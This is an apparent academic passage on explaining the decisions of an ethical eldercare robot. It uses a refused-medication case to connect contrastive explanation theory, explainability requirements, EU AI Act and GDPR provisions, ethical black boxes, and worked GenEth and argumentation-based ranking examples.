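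People's why-questions are contrastive. Someone who asks why an event happened wants to know why it happened instead of something else, often without saying what. Miller calls the actual event the fact and the alternative the foil, terms he takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving it closed, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat explains both. The robot can easily make the same mistake. "A missed dose could harm you" explains why it warned the patient instead of leaving her alone, but not why it warned her instead of calling the nurse, since possible harm is a reason for either. A better answer to the second question is that a warning leaves the decision with her.

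The foil can also concern another person or another time. The patient may wonder why the robot warns her but not her husband, or why it warned her today when it only reminded her yesterday. Lipton argued that contrastive questions are generally easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because the answer needs to give only the difference between the two cases. But the robot has to identify which two cases to compare. Miller notes that if it interprets a bare "why?" as "why did you warn me rather than not warn me?", it has to list every cause. He suggests using abnormality to guess the foil. People tend to ask about events that surprise them, so the foil is usually what they expected, which the robot can partly infer from its behaviour on previous mornings.

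People also rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. They are good at choosing one or two causes from a very large number, though with some bias. They find causes more satisfying than statistics. Telling the patient that the robot warns people in 93% of similar cases would not help her much unless someone also explained what produces the pattern. Miller reports that most researchers no longer accept Hempel's deductive model as a theory of everyday explanation. Nor do they accept the psychologist Harold Kelley's statistical model, in which people look for what varies with the event.

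Finally, explanations are social. A speaker adapts them to what the listener already believes. The patient presumably knows that she refused the pill, while the nurse does not. Miller concludes from this that displaying a chain of causes is not the same as explaining, even if a user could work out an explanation from it.

Bertram Malle's theory adds an account of what people cite. In Malle's view, people first distinguish intentional from unintentional behaviour. They explain unintentional behaviour by mere causes, such as a slippery floor. For intentional behaviour they have three kinds of explanation, all of which one could give of the robot's warning:

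- A *reason explanation* cites the mental states in light of which the agent acted. The robot registered a refusal and aimed to prevent harm.
- A *causal history explanation* cites the background of those reasons. Ethicists judged certain cases in a certain way, and the software learned its ranking from them.
- An *enabling factor explanation* cites what made the action possible. The robot had a working speaker and was in the same room.

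Knobe and Malle say that people most commonly explain intentional behaviour with reasons, meaning beliefs, desires and "valuings". Miller notes that causal history explanations can make an agent seem less rational and less in control. A patient who hears only that ethicists trained the robot also learns nothing she can dispute about what it did this morning. An accident investigator may want that history, though, because the fault could lie in the training cases.

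Maartje de Graaf and Malle argued in *How People Explain Action (and Autonomous Intelligent Systems Should Too)* (2017) that machines should use this framework too. People treat autonomous systems as intentional agents, so they will expect the same kinds of explanation from them as from each other. Two later surveys, reported in *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025), support the premise. In the first, 54 people explained what vehicles did in 14 driving scenarios. In the second, 356 people rated the explanations. Whether the driver was human or autonomous, they rated explanations by purpose above counterfactual ones, which describe what would have happened if something had been different.

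These ratings are weaker evidence than they may seem, because they measure what people like to hear, and people can like a false explanation. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better than the true cause if the aim is to generate trust. A care robot should not do this. If the patient takes her pill because of an invented reason, she has lost the chance to object to the real one, and her trust is no longer based on how the robot decides. Human explanation is a good model for the form of the robot's answer but a worse one for its accuracy, since Miller himself describes everyday talk of beliefs and desires as an account of "how we think we think".

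### Explainability as a quality of the system

Software engineers would encounter the demand for explainability in a requirements document. Requirements engineering is the part of computer science that defines what a system must do and maintains that definition. It distinguishes functions, such as delivering a pill, from non-functional requirements, such as how fast or how securely the system must perform them. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) proposes treating explainability as a special non-functional requirement. It separates specifying that a system must be explainable from specifying the explanations and how to produce them. A manufacturer could satisfy the general demand on paper and still get the explanations wrong, for instance by providing a log that only its own staff can read.

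*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) quotes a template for such requirements that Köhl and colleagues wrote in 2019. It states that a system must be explainable for a target group, in a context, with respect to some aspect of the thing to be explained. For the refused dose, the target group might be older patients with no technical training, and the context their own home just after a warning. The thing to be explained is the warning, and the aspect is why the robot did not leave the patient alone. Köhl and colleagues counted something as an explanation only if it makes a representative member of the group understand that aspect. Later critics objected that the definition leaves open what needs explaining. That is true, but the template at least requires someone to specify it, and Miller's foils are a good way to do so.

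The definition in *Exploring Explainability* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2021) also includes an explainer that enables the addressee to understand by giving her information. The explainer need not be the system itself, so the robot would count as explainable to the patient if a nurse could read its record and tell her what happened. If the robot has to answer by itself at three in the morning, that must be written into the requirement.

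In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence?*, Langer and colleagues (2021) connected explanations to what different stakeholders want. An explanation should produce understanding that helps satisfy a desire, such as the desire for fair or safe decisions. They distinguished two ways to satisfy such a desire. With safety, for example, the system may actually be safe, or the stakeholder may become able to judge whether it is. Explanations contribute most directly to this ability to judge. If the nurse reads the robot's reasons and correctly concludes that its call was a mistake, the explanation has worked, even though she will now think less of the robot. A test that measures only her satisfaction with the robot would count the explanation as a failure.

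The terminology remains unsettled. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) still finds many competing definitions and sets out to combine them into a standard one. The ambiguity also causes problems in practice. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), a study with practitioners at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck, found in its preliminary results that ambiguous concepts lead to underspecified requirements, so nobody can properly check whether the product satisfies them.

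Asking users what they want is not enough. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes a "why-not mentality", in which people accept an explanation when offered one because they don't think of the drawbacks. The patient might agree in an interview that the robot should explain everything, and then switch off its voice after two days. Watching which questions she actually asks would be safer.

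### Complete explanations and short ones

The three disciplines conflict most sharply over how much an explanation should include. Hempel's argument is valid only if it includes every premise, but Miller presents evidence that people want one or two causes. In *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. He found some evidence that people prefer contrastive answers and that such answers increase trust and perceived understanding. But explanations had no clear overall benefit, and in some situations giving a full explanation was worse than giving none.

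A short answer can mislead, because whoever selects the causes can leave out an awkward one. Suppose the robot was barely confident that the patient had refused. "A missed dose could harm you" would be true and easy to understand, but it would leave out the most doubtful part of the decision. The best solution is probably to keep a complete record and draw the short answer from it by a fixed rule. The answer should name the consideration that favoured the chosen action over the foil, and the fact about the situation that made it relevant. An investigator can then check the record to see what the robot left out.

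This division also fits a disagreement in the literature Miller surveys. He is inclined to think that every why-question has a foil, but the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber deny this. They think some people ask plain questions about a fact, which call for an uninterrupted chain of causes. The patient's question after a warning is almost certainly contrastive, but the investigator may well be asking a plain one.

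Whether an explanation should include a probability depends on what the probability is for. Miller's finding is evidence against using a statistic to explain why the robot acted. The robot should still report how sure it was of its facts, because the nurse needs to know this to decide whether to get into her car.

A harder conflict concerns what makes an explanation successful. Davidson requires the cited reason to have caused the action, whereas requirements engineers require the addressee to understand the explanation. Many studies measure understanding only by asking people whether they understood. A robot could do very well on such a measure by telling every patient a simple, sensible story, even if the story did not reflect its actual ranking. Because no single test covers both conditions, the specification needs one criterion that compares the explanation with the decision and another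 that checks what a person can do after hearing it.

### What standards and laws ask for

The engineering association IEEE published its standard IEEE 7001-2021, *Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, in March 2022. It names five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public, certifiers and auditors, incident investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings. Each group has its own scale, from level 0 (no transparency) to level 5. Winfield, Booth and colleagues described the draft standard's scales in a 2021 paper. For users, level 1 was documentation and level 2 was interactive training material. At level 3, the user could ask for a brief, immediate explanation of what the system had just done. Level 4 added questions about what it would do in a given situation, and level 5 was a continuous explanation that adapted to the user's needs.

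A system that lets a patient ask "why did you warn me?" therefore needs at least level 3. The standard is useful because it requires a manufacturer to state a separate level for each group. But it does not specify which level a product needs, and testers need numerical limits for "brief" and "immediate" before they can use those terms.

People often confuse two provisions of the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers, the organisations that use them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that include, where applicable, information relevant to explaining the output. Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right covers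 systems in most of the high-risk categories listed in the Act's Annex III. It applies only if the deployer based the decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

These provisions were meant to apply from August 2026 in most cases. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law, in effect since July 27, had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk duties, and the European Commission's original proposal postponed only parts of that chapter. But the right in Article 86 depends on the classification rules, which are in the postponed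 part. It is therefore debatable whether anyone can rely on that right before December 2027.

Article 86 may not apply to the eldercare robot. If the robot is high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess, Article 13 will apply to it from August 2028, but Article 86 will not, because it covers only systems listed in Annex III. The robot could come under Annex III if, for example, its alerts helped to set priorities for emergency care. The patient could then ask the care service about a decision it based on an alert. The wording of Article 86 would fit the robot's own warning poorly, since no deployer decided to give it.

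The General Data Protection Regulation is already in force and may reach further. It gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. On February 27, 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the company responsible must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must submit them to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side.

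The ruling resembles the solution proposed above for short and complete explanations. It calls for a selected explanation in plain language, and the words "actually applied" rule out one that is convenient but false. The right covers only decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects, and a single warning about a pill probably doesn't qualify. A care service that automatically cut a patient's visits because of the robot's refusal log would find it much harder to argue that the right didn't apply.

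The investigator needs a record made while the robot was operating, which neither a spoken answer nor a letter from the care service can provide. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which continuously records sensor readings and relevant internal states. They argued that without one it would be much harder to discover why a robot caused an accident, and so to establish who was responsible. In 2022, they and two colleagues published a draft open standard for these recorders in social robots. It covers sensor data, actuator data (what the robot's motors and other moving parts did) and control decisions. If a robot ranks actions by duties, the record has to include the ranking, because sensor and motor data alone would show that the robot approached the patient and spoke,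 but not that preventing harm outranked respecting the patient's autonomy.

Such a recorder runs all day in a sick person's home, and the more complete its record is, the more it reveals about her illness and her visitors. The manufacturer should therefore limit who can read the record and how long it is kept. The AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which is a reasonable minimum.

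### A requirement for the refused dose

A manufacturer might write, "The robot shall provide appropriate explanations so that patients and staff find its decisions transparent and trustworthy." No test could show that a robot violates this requirement, because any sentence the robot utters is an explanation of some kind and nobody has said who decides what is appropriate. A real example comes from a study in which Obaidi and colleagues asked 18 software developers to rate requirements, some of which engineers had written with help from a language model. Among the requirements written with that help, the one whose wording the developers rated least helpful for implementation called for in-app explanations to make a mathematics app's interface "easier to understand". It did not specify which parts were hard to understand, when the explanations should appear, or how to check that they had worked.

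Their guideline lists ten properties of a well-written requirement, including verifiability (an objective test exists) and singularity (each requirement covers one thing). They left out correctness, although practitioners ranked it highly, because a reader can't tell from the text alone whether a requirement meets the real need. The version below gives each of the three addressees a separate question.

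| Addressee | Question | Content | Timing | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Why did you warn me instead of leaving me alone? | What the robot registered, the duty that ranked the warning higher, and what happens if she still refuses, in at most 40 words | The robot starts to answer within 3 seconds, whenever she asks before the next dose | The answer matches the record for every combination of facts that leads to a warning. After hearing it, at least 45 of 50 people like the intended patients can say why the robot warned them and what comes next |
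| Nurse | Why did the robot call me instead of warning her again? | Times of the refusal and the warning, how sure the robot was of the refusal, what missing this drug can do, and the duty that decided | In the alert itself, before she decides what to do; she can read it in 30 seconds | In 40 test alerts, 10 of them with a planted error, nurses on average find at least 8 errors and dispute no more than 3 of the 30 sound alerts |
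| Investigator | What led from the sensor readings to the action? | Time-stamped readings, the facts the robot derived, the duty scores of all six actions, the version of the principle, the chosen action, and what the robot told anyone about it | The robot records the decision before it acts; the record is available within 24 hours of a request and for at least six months | Using only the record and the archived software, an outsider reproduces the choice in all of 100 randomly drawn decisions and finds the fault in at least 9 of 10 faulty test logs |

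No law or standard sets the thresholds, so they are starting points for negotiation between the manufacturer, the care service and the people who will live with the robot. The robot might tell the patient, "I registered that you refused your nine o'clock pill. Missing it could harm you, and I put that above leaving you undisturbed. If you still refuse, I will tell the nurse." By Miller's account the first sentence is superfluous, because the patient knows what she did, but it lets her correct the robot if she has in fact swallowed the pill. If she then asks why the robot didn't call the nurse at once, that is a new foil, and the manufacturer should specify the answer to it in a separate row.

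Because the robot represents its situation as ten yes-or-no facts, a tester can check the patient's answer in every combination that leads to a warning. A similar criterion for a system that works directly from camera images could only be checked on a sample of situations. The comprehension test always needs a sample of people, and a small sample leaves the true pass rate uncertain. If 18 of 20 people pass, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 68% to 99%. If 45 of 50 pass, it runs from about 78% to 97%.

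The nurse's row is the most demanding because it tests whether the reasons let her catch a mistake. One planted error might be an alert that describes a missed vitamin tablet as dangerous. It is just as important to count the sound alerts she disputes, since a nurse who rejected everything would find all ten errors. The design also has a gap, because a robot that stores a refusal only as yes or no cannot report how sure it was. The engineers would have to add a measure of confidence to pass.

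A robot that answers every question with "for your safety" complies with the vague requirement, and so does one that reads out its entire learned principle. The first fails the requirement in the patient's row because it doesn't say what it registered or what it will do next. The second exceeds the 40-word limit, so it fails even without a test of whether people understand it.

The 50 people in the comprehension test have to resemble the robot's actual patients. Results from students would be poor evidence that an 85-year-old woman with bad hearing would understand the explanation. A patient with advanced dementia may not be able to pass the test however the explanation is worded. For such a patient, the requirement should also name someone else to receive the explanation, such as a daughter who makes medical decisions on the patient's behalf, and the manufacturer would have to test the explanation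 on people in that position too.

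## Building a value-driven agent that can justify its choice

To meet the requirement for the refused dose, the robot has to name the duty that led it to rank the warning above leaving the patient alone. It can do that only if it ranks actions by duties and keeps the ranking in a form that another program can read. The Andersons' value-driven agent does the ranking. Liao and colleagues added a layer of formal arguments to it and published enough of the numbers for anyone to check the result by hand.

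### Learning from pairs of actions

The ranking comes from GenEth, which learns by comparing two actions at a time. Anderson and Anderson (2014) illustrate this with a car that can take control from its driver. An ethicist describes a situation, judges which action is better, and scores both actions on every duty at stake. The score is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it.

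In one driving example, there is an object in the road and the driver moves into a clear lane. Each action the system could take has three scores, for preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy, in that order. Taking control scores (1, -1, -1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, -1, 1). The ethicist prefers leaving the driver alone. GenEth subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's and stores the result, (0, 0, 2), as a positive case. Subtracting in the opposite order gives the negative case, (0, 0, -2).

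GenEth turns such cases into a list of clauses, each of which sets a lower bound for the difference on every duty. One action is preferable to another if the differences between them reach all the bounds in at least one clause. GenEth starts with a single clause whose bounds are as low as the scores allow, here (-2, -2, -2). Both cases pass it, so GenEth raises the bounds until the negative case fails, and raising the bound on autonomy to -1 is enough.

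In the second case the driver keeps wandering out of his lane with nothing ahead. The ethicist now prefers taking control, which gives the positive case (0, 2, -2) and the negative case (0, -2, 2). A single clause can't cover both positive cases, because it would have to accept a difference of 0 on lane-keeping together with -2 on autonomy, and would then also accept the first negative case. GenEth therefore adds a second clause. An action is preferable if it is at least 1 better on lane-keeping, or if it is no more than 1 worse on lane-keeping and no more than 1 worse on autonomy.

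Anderson and Anderson used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that derives logical rules from positive and negative examples. The finished principle covers every positive case and no negative one. They chose this technique partly because it works with few examples and partly because people can use the resulting clauses to explain a decision. They had also proved earlier that giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the scores cannot capture how the duties trade off.

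GenEth raises a bound only when a case requires it, so a very low bound is ambiguous. The ethicists may have thought the duty should never block a choice of this kind, or nobody may have entered a case that tested it.

### Scoring the refused dose

The robot's principle has ten clauses and covers seven duties: to honour commitments, maintain readiness, minimize harm to the patient, maximize good to the patient, minimize non-interaction, respect autonomy and prevent persistent immobility. The project's ethicist developed these duties with GenEth.

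Before it can apply the principle, the robot has to represent its situation as ten yes-or-no perceptions. In the case of the refused dose, which Liao and colleagues call S1, four are true: the medication is due, the robot has reminded the patient, she has refused, and the battery is full. The other six are false: the battery is low, there is no interaction, the patient has been immobile for a long time, the robot has engaged her, it has warned her, and it has had a warning ignored. A decision tree, a branching series of tests on these perceptions, then gives each action its scores. The tree comes from examples the ethicist supplied. A score of 1 means that an action somewhat satisfies a duty, and 2 means that it does so to a large degree. Negative scores measure violation in the same way.

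| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Look for a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 0 | -1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readiness | 1 | -1 | -1 | 0 | 0 | -1 |
| Harm | -1 | -1 | -1 | 1 | 1 | -1 |
| Good | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | -1 | -2 | 0 |
| Immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rows measure duties, so the 1 for a warning in the "Harm" row means that the warning helps keep the patient from harm. The next table gives the lower bounds in each of the ten clauses, with one column per clause. A bound of -4 is the lowest possible, so it excludes nothing.

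| Duty | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 | u5 | u6 | u7 | u8 | u9 | u10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | -1 | -1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | -1 | 1 | 0 | -1 |
| Readiness | -4 | -4 | -3 | -3 | -1 | -3 | -4 | -3 | 3 | -4 |
| Harm | -4 | -4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Good | -2 | -2 | -1 | 1 | 0 | -1 | -2 | -2 | -2 | -1 |
| Interaction | -4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | -4 | -4 | 0 | -4 |
| Autonomy | -4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | -1 | -4 | -4 | 0 | -4 |
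| Immobility | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | -1 |

To compare warning with charging, the robot subtracts one column of scores from the other:

(0, 0, 1, -1, 0, -1, 0) - (0, 1, -1, -1, 0, 0, 0) = (0, -1, 2, 0, 0, -1, 0)

Warning is 1 worse than charging on readiness, 2 better on harm and 1 worse on autonomy. These differences meet every bound in clause u7, which requires an advantage of at least 1 on harm and sets loose bounds on most other duties. The differences for charging over warning are (0, 1, -2, 0, 0, 1, 0), and they satisfy no clause. Only u1 and u2 allow any loss on harm, and both require an advantage on preventing immobility, which charging doesn't have.

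Repeating this for the other pairs gives a complete order: warn, notify, look for a task, charge, engage, remind. So the robot warns her.

The same clauses give a different result when the scores change. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) shows a set of scores in which reminding gets 1 for honouring commitments and the other five actions each get -1. The paper ranks reminding first, and the clauses above do too, since u8 alone puts it ahead of the other five.

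Ten perceptions give the robot little information on which to base these scores. None of them records which drug the patient has refused, so the robot gives a missed vitamin tablet the same harm score as a missed heart drug. Unless engineers added that information, the robot could not tell the nurse how missing the drug could affect the patient. Dennis and Fisher found the same weakness in GenEth and comparable systems. The published case studies either used very simple methods to gather evidence or supplied it ready-made, and concentrated on the reasoning that came afterwards.

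Dennis and Fisher also noticed that the duties are very different from one another. Readiness is mainly a matter of battery charge, while good to the patient is far more abstract. The clauses compare each duty only with itself, so a 1 for readiness need not be the same amount as a 1 for good. But somebody still has to decide what counts as "some" good and what counts as "much", and that decision can change the ranking.

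### The argumentation layer

Sorting gives the robot a winner. To set out why it won, Liao and colleagues use assumption-based argumentation, a formal system for reasoning from claims that one accepts provisionally. Its main terms are these:

- An *assumption* is a claim that one accepts unless something tells against it. For the robot, each assumption is that the scores of a certain action are acceptable in the situation.
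- The *contrary* of an assumption is the claim that would defeat it, here that the action's scores are not acceptable.
- An argument uses rules to draw a conclusion from assumptions. It *attacks* another argument if its conclusion is the contrary of an assumption in the other.
- The *grounded extension* is the most cautious set of arguments that one can accept together. To find it, accept every argument that nothing attacks and reject every argument that those attack. Then accept any argument that has lost all its attackers, and repeat until nothing changes.

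The robot constructs its arguments from two kinds of rule. An action rule lets it argue for performing an action on the grounds that the action's scores are acceptable. There is one such rule for each action that satisfies at least one duty, which in S1 means charging, warning, notifying and looking for a task. A principle rule lets the robot argue from a clause and one action's acceptable scores that another action's scores are not acceptable. For example, clause u7 and the acceptable scores of warning count against charging.

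Liao and colleagues list six principle rules for S1. Three start from warning and attack charging, notifying and looking for a task. Two start from notifying and attack charging and looking for a task. The last starts from looking for a task and attacks charging.

That makes ten arguments, four for actions and six against. No clause ranks anything above a warning, so nothing attacks the argument for warning or the three attacks that start from it. Those four are therefore accepted. They defeat the arguments for charging, notifying and looking for a task, and the three remaining attacks, which rest on the scores of notifying or of looking for a task. No argument is left undecided, and warning is the only action with an accepted argument.

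The agent explains an action by reporting whether the argument for it was accepted or rejected, and why. The argument for warning is accepted because nothing attacks its assumption. The argument for charging is rejected because u7 and the scores for warning attack it, and both are accepted.

A nurse could do little with that. Liao and colleagues criticise the logical proofs in other systems because some people will never be able to follow them, and an argument graph has the same problem. They do go some way towards plain language by putting the duties back in. In the comparison with charging, for instance, they leave out good to the patient, because both actions violate that duty equally. Someone could use their method to write two explanations for a nurse who finds the warning in the robot's record:

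- "I warned her because that lowered the risk from the missed dose, and none of my other options ranked above it. The warning did put some pressure on her."
- "I did not go to charge because that would have left her at risk. Charging would have kept me readier for the next task and put no pressure on her, but I rank lowering the risk above both."

Liao and colleagues left for future work both dialogue and the use of social-science findings about explanation. They still concluded that systems able to argue formally for their actions are more likely to gain users' trust, though they did not test this on users.

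The argument graph cannot answer some reasonable questions. The nurse might ask why the robot did not remind the patient again. Reminding satisfies no duty in S1, so the robot never builds an argument for it and has no rejected argument to report. A program that consulted the clauses directly could reply that another reminder would have left the patient at risk, because warning minus reminding is (1, 1, 2, 0, 0, -1, 0), which meets u7, u8 and u10.

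Liao and colleagues leave such actions out because they consider them less preferable from the start. Their clauses do not always support this. An action that scored 0 on all seven duties would satisfy none of them, yet it would be preferable to charging in S1 under four of the ten clauses.

### Perceptions that conflict

The arguments so far depend on the robot's facts being correct. Liao and colleagues add a second set, about the facts themselves, and illustrate it with a faulty battery. The robot perceives that its battery is both low and full, and that the battery is behaving abnormally. Under one rule, a low battery is not full, and under another, a full battery is not low, provided that it is working normally.

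The argument that the battery is not low depends on the assumption that the battery is normal, which the abnormal reading defeats. The robot concludes that the battery is low and scores its actions again. Charging now gets 2 for readiness instead of 1, but a warning still ranks first. If an engineer asks why the robot ignored the "full" reading, it can cite the argument that defeated that reading.

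In this example the refusal is assumed to be a fact. The same method could also cover the refusal, for instance with a rule that an empty pill cup is evidence against it. A robot with that rule could tell the nurse that it had registered a refusal but that the cup was empty, which would be more useful to her than just "refused". It still couldn't tell her how probable the refusal was, because the arguments contain no probabilities.

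### Several reasons for one choice

The explanation is less settled than the six attacks suggest. The calculations from here to the end of the next sub-section apply Liao and colleagues' definitions to their published numbers but do not appear in their paper.

Warning the patient scores 1 higher than notifying the nurse on autonomy and the same on every other duty. For this comparison, Liao and colleagues cite clause u5, which requires the preferred action to be at least as good on every duty, except that it may be 1 worse on readiness. But the difference also meets u3, which requires an advantage of at least 1 on autonomy. An explanation based on u5 would be that a warning was no worse than a call on any duty, while one based on u3 would be that a warning leaves more of the decision with the patient. Both are true, but only the u3 explanation gives the nurse the reason the robot did not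 call her.

It also matters which clause the program used. If the program tries the clauses in the printed order, it stops at u3 and never reaches u5, so an explanation that cites u5 would not report the step that determined the choice.

The overlap is not rare. Warning and notifying each beat charging by both u7 and u10. If every clause that holds produces its own rule, as the definition implies, S1 has nine principle rules instead of six. The extra rules don't change which action wins, but they give the robot more than one explanation of why it won.

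One way around this is to test the duties and ignore the clause numbers. If warning and notifying had the same autonomy score, all their scores would be identical. Each would then meet u5 against the other, and the principle would not favor either. The robot can therefore safely tell the nurse that autonomy decided the choice, whichever clause the program used.

The same kind of test shows how little autonomy counts once the harm scores differ. In u7 the bound on autonomy is -4, so no loss of autonomy can stop that clause from holding. Suppose the ethicist decides that a nurse can do more about a missed dose than a warning can, and scores notifying 2 for harm instead of 1. Notifying then beats warning under u7 and u10, and the robot calls the nurse without warning the patient first. Telling the patient "I weighed the risk to you against your wishes" would mislead her, because her wishes could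 not have changed the result.

The -4 also does not show that any ethicist thought harm should outrank autonomy so completely. It may only mean that no training case involved restricting a patient's freedom too much for a small reduction in harm. An obvious case to add would be a competent adult who refuses a minor drug after thinking it over.

### Actions that the principle cannot rank

A small change in one score can leave the robot's top actions unranked. Suppose looking for a task scored 2 for good to the patient instead of 1. The scale allows this, although neither matrix printed by Liao and colleagues has a 2 for that duty. Subtracting the scores for looking for a task from those for warning then gives (0, 1, 2, -3, 0, -1, 0). No clause allows a loss of more than 2 on good, so warning no longer beats looking for a task. Looking for a task does not beat warning either, because it is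 2 worse on harm.

Since nothing attacks the argument for either action, the grounded extension contains both arguments. The robot would have the same explanation whether it warned the patient or left her alone, which is that nothing attacks the argument for what it did. It has to do one or the other, and its choice might depend on something with no ethical significance, such as the order in which the program lists the actions.

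Anderson and Anderson describe a principle as sorting actions into ranks, with equal preference within each rank. In the changed example, warning is preferred to notifying, but looking for a task is not ranked against either. Two unranked actions cannot simply be called tied, because if looking for a task were equal to both warning and notifying, those two would have to be equal to each other.

Liao and colleagues discuss a different problem, in which one clause ranks a pair of actions one way and another ranks them the opposite way. They accept that the principle then gives no ethical justification for choosing either action. Their low-battery example contains such a pair, although they state that its rules are the same as in S1. Charging is now 3 better on readiness than looking for a task and 2 worse on good, which meets u9. The differences in the other direction meet u4.

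This causes no problem as long as a warning beats both. But suppose the patient had taken her pill and the two best options were charging and looking for a task, with the same differences between them. The arguments for them would attack each other and the grounded extension would contain neither, although a robot with a low battery should be able to choose. Liao and colleagues illustrate this kind of stalemate with a textbook example about Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker, and so presumably a pacifist, but also a Republican, and so presumably not one.

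The robot could detect a stalemate and report that its principle does not settle the choice. Engineers could get the same result when the choice is between warning and looking for a task by making any two unranked actions attack each other. The robot could then pass the choice to a person, which would fit the Andersons' view that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree.

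### The ethicists behind the principle

Anderson and Anderson evaluated GenEth with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about dilemmas in four areas: reminding patients about medication, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question.

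That figure somewhat overstates the program's success. One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, the result is 95 of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions also came from training cases, where the program necessarily reproduces the verdict it learned. Agreement on those questions is evidence that other ethicists share the verdict, but it doesn't show that the clauses give good answers in new situations.

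The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who refuses treatment or accept the refusal as final. Anderson and Anderson thought a machine was less likely to work in such a sensitive area. Yet the eldercare robot comes close to trying to change a patient's mind whenever it responds to a refused dose with a warning.

The test did not cover the robot's ten clauses. Dennis and Fisher report that the Andersons later connected GenEth to a simulator for the Nao, a small humanoid robot, and evaluated it in scenarios with the six actions. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Vincent Berenz then presented virtual and physical versions in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018). Demonstrations like these can show that the robot chooses the action its designers intended. To establish whether the ten clauses are acceptable, ethicists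 outside the project would have to judge them, preferably using cases near the bounds, such as a slight reduction in harm with a large loss of autonomy.

The method relies on ethicists agreeing. Anderson and Anderson expect them to agree in many areas where machines are likely to work, partly because they think people agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. They also think GenEth is useful when ethicists disagree, since it can show whether the disagreement is about which features matter, their degree or their relative weight. A survey described on Robohub, a robotics website, uses almost the same scenario but leaves open whether there is a consensus. A patient called Annie refuses her medication, and respondents judge which of the robot's possible actions are permissible given various consequences for her health.

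Other researchers have designed their robots to need less agreement about ethics. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) cite studies in which ethical requirements vary even between parts of the same region. Their simulated eldercare robot uses an architecture inspired by virtue ethics, and its designers can tune its character to suit the place where it works. Chen, Arkin and colleagues, in *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, start from the lack of an agreed moral theory and draw cases from several ethical frameworks. Both projects are alternatives to the Andersons' agent and do not extend its explanations. The survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) lists GenEth as the latest of the Andersons' systems, after MedEthEx and EthEl, although it uses that name for both the robot and the learning program.

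A nurse who doubts that u7 is right might want to see the judgements behind it. Anderson and Anderson wrote in 2014 that one can trace clauses back to their training cases and cite those cases as further justification, by analogy. GenEth's interface draws a graph linking each case to a clause it satisfies. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their formal model does not represent this relation, so the robot's arguments can cite a clause but not the cases behind it.

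Adding it would take more than a single link from each clause to a case. In one driving case, there is a bale of hay in the road and another vehicle close behind, and the ethicist prefers that the car take control. That case satisfies both the clause about preventing collisions and the one about preventing harm to people, so it supports two different explanations. The negative cases also matter, because GenEth raises a clause's bounds to exclude them. To understand why u7 allows a loss of 2 on good to the patient but not a loss of 3, the nurse would probably need to see a case in which an ethicist thought the other action was right.

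## Explaining a choice made by weighing or ranking reasons

Baum and colleagues designed their 2019 framework for a robot that has sound moral rules but can't determine which of them applies. The robot weighs its reasons by how likely they are to hold, whereas the arguments of the Andersons' robot contain no probabilities. Other designs, based on work by the philosopher John Horty, rank reasons without numbers. In both the weighing and the ranking designs, the record that produces the decision is also meant to explain it.

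### A filter that needs full knowledge

The framework starts with a *deontic filter*, a procedure that removes the options a robot's moral principles forbid. Each principle specifies which options are permissible under a certain condition. Designers sort the principles into ranks. In a given situation, the robot takes the highest-ranked principles that apply and keeps only the options that all of them permit. It then chooses the remaining option with the highest expected utility, which measures how well the option serves the robot's ordinary goals.

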